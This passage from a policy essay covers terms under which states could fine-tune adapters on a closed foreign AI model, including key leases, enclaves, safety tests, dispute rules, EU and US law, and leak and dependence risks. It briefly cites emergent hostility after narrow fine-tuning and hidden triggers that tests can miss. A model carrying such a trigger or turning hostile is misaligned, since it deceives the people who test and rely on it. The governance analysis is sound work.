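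The parties shouldn't have to vote on every job, only on changes to the list of approved programs. Their servers can release shares automatically to any entitled state that runs a program on the list. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could discover a flaw, exploit it and then block the repair by withholding its signature, so security fixes need a lower threshold than other changes. For example, two of the five parties could be allowed to suspend a flawed program for 14 days while the others decide whether to replace it.

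### Tests, secret data and updates

The agreement should fix the content and passing score of the safety tests in advance and set a deadline for results. A failure should affect only the adapter that failed, so that a bad cyber adapter doesn't stop the courts from using theirs.

The state's data need protection even when nobody can read them, because patterns of use can also reveal secrets. If a cyber agency starts ten training jobs on a Sunday night, the holder can guess that somebody has broken into the agency's network. The program could report monthly totals instead of individual jobs. If secret files or weights leak, the other side needs to know quickly. The Cardiff treaty requires national agencies to report any suspected disclosure promptly, investigate it and share the results, and the same rule would work just as well here.

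Because an adapter fits only the model it was trained on, the agreement should forbid the holder from changing the base model without notice. It should also require the holder to keep the old version available for a fixed time after its replacement arrives. At the price assumed earlier, if twenty states shared the cost of renting eight GPUs for the old version, each would pay about $17,500 per year. During the overlap, the ministry could retrain its adapter and run its tests on both versions before switching.

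### Suspension and disputes

How fast the holder can stop the model depends on how long an enclave may use the key before renewing it. Google's connected servers stop after 30 minutes without contact. Aarne and Petrie's irrevocable sharing has no limit. With a 90-day *key lease*, an adapter already running on machines that the state controls could have kept working throughout the 19-day shutdown in June 2026. But the holder would have to wait up to 90 days to stop a state that was misusing the model. The enclave also needs a clock that the host can't turn back, or the host could extend the lease indefinitely.

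The agreement should list the grounds for suspension, such as an attempt to extract the weights, and require a written reason. "National security" without further detail would cover almost anything, but the holder's government will probably want a security exception. The Cardiff treaty has one. Disputes under it go first to the joint committee, then to direct negotiation and finally to binding arbitration, but any other government involved can block arbitration on security grounds. Most serious disputes over an AI model would involve security, so the same exception would leave the beneficiary with little protection.

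Arbitrators with security clearances would be a better solution, but delay would still be a problem because the Cardiff rules allow three months just to appoint the panel. The ministry may care more about what happens in the meantime than about the final ruling.

### Two adapters under the same rules

Suppose the ministry's country signs an agreement with these terms and wants both a legal-language adapter and a cyber-defence adapter. Leases last 90 days for models with the normal safeguards and seven days for models with fewer. If a dispute begins, the adapter keeps running until its lease ends, and an independent auditor can extend the lease.

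| Term | Legal-language adapter | Cyber-defence adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafting court rulings | Analysing malware and attacks on government networks |
| Training | Standard LoRA program | Reinforcement learning, with the agency's own checking program kept away from the weights |
| Base model | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals on malware, released only to this agency |
| Safety tests | Standard questions in the national language and in the layout of a judgment | The same, in the format of the agency's files, plus questions about attacking other networks |
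| Secret data | Unpublished files stay encrypted | The same, and job times appear only in monthly totals |
| Key lease | 90 days | Seven days |

The legal adapter fits these rules easily because the ministry needs one program and perhaps one new adapter a year. The cyber agency's checking program changes too often for anyone to approve each version, so the approval should cover only the barrier that keeps that program away from the weights.

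Restricting the cyber adapter to "defence" also does little to limit its use, since a model that finds weaknesses in the state's own servers can find them in a neighbour's. The enclave could restrict which networks the model contacts directly, but a person could still copy the model's answers into another tool.

If the holder's government sided with that neighbour in a border dispute and wanted to stop both adapters, the courts would have up to 90 days to switch to their open model, while the cyber agency would have at most a week, possibly during an attack. The short lease is understandable, since few governments would leave a capable hacking tool with a state that had become hostile. A cyber agency should therefore use the shared model only for work that its own tools could take over within a week.

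### Who is legally responsible for the adapted model

The agreement also has to specify who is responsible for the model's behaviour. In the European Union, the AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, somebody who modifies a model also becomes a provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for models in the most capable class is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

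The ministry's training job takes 9.6 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/3,500 of that fallback threshold. Even fully retraining a 400-billion-weight model on 8.6 billion tokens, the amount of Estonian text in the national project, would take about 2 × 10²² operations, still well below the threshold. The state would therefore stay outside this category in nearly all adaptations of a leading model.

The computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor measure of its danger, because training on 6,000 coding examples made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects. The holder of the weights might remain the model's only provider even though the state chose the data. The agreement could make the holder responsible for the base model and the approved program, and the state responsible for its data and for how its officials use the adapted model.

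The ministry would have other duties under the AI Act however much training it did. The Act classes systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, so if the ministry builds a tool for drafting rulings and puts it into service, it would probably be the tool's provider. It would need technical information about a base model it can't inspect, so the agreement should oblige the holder to supply that information. A cyber tool used only for national security would fall outside the Act, so the two adapters could face quite different laws.

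American controls are less predictable. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the closed weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The June 2026 order then restricted even remote use. An agreement with an American holder should therefore include the US government's advance permission for the state's officials to use the model, for encrypted weights to enter the country if the state hosts them, and for the adapter to leave the enclave. The US government could still withdraw that permission, but doing so would break its own agreement as well as disrupt a company's contract.

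### Leaks, misuse and dependence

Every right the agreement grants, whether state hosting, custom training code or a long key lease, makes the model easier to steal or misuse, and each additional state adds to the risk. If twenty states each host the model and each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one site loses them that year is 18 per cent. The true figure for each site is unknown, but one loss would end the protection of non-release for everyone.

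Misuse is harder to limit than theft, because even good tests can miss a hidden trigger. A state that deserved a licence to analyse malware when it signed might also have a very different government five years later. This is a strong argument against sharing that the holder can never revoke, and against giving every agency a version with fewer refusals. It is a much weaker argument against letting the state train an adapter for court rulings with an approved program on an outside company's machines.

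A beneficiary could object that customising a model with somebody else's permission is not sovereignty. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* argues that a state relying on foreign AI must accept that access can end at any time, that foreign law protects its data and that foreign designers chose the model's worldview. An adapter might improve how the model writes about local law, but the holder would still control access to the model. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and that the US could use it to reinforce its dominance. Dennis and colleagues also list coercion among the risks of benefit sharing.

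Adaptation could deepen the dependence, because after several years the ministry's staff, tests and working habits would have developed around one supplier's model. Courts can write rulings today without a foreign model, so the agreement would create a dependence that doesn't yet exist. The argument Bronk made to the Lords committee about British F-35s therefore doesn't apply to courts. Bronk said that worrying about American interference with the jets misses the point, because Britain depends on the US for so much of its defence anyway.

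The OECD-hosted article proposes that mid-sized economies pay jointly to train a model and then each run it independently. Members would help decide how to build the model and could keep their own copies. But American firms control nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and Europe about 5 per cent, so a joint model might lag behind the leading models for years. If members chose to keep its weights secret from one another, they would need to settle the same questions about keys, tests and disputes.

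A state that accepts a foreign model in the meantime can limit its dependence by insisting on a long lease, a share of the key and the right to keep developing its own alternative. The holder is more likely to agree if the state can credibly refuse the deal.
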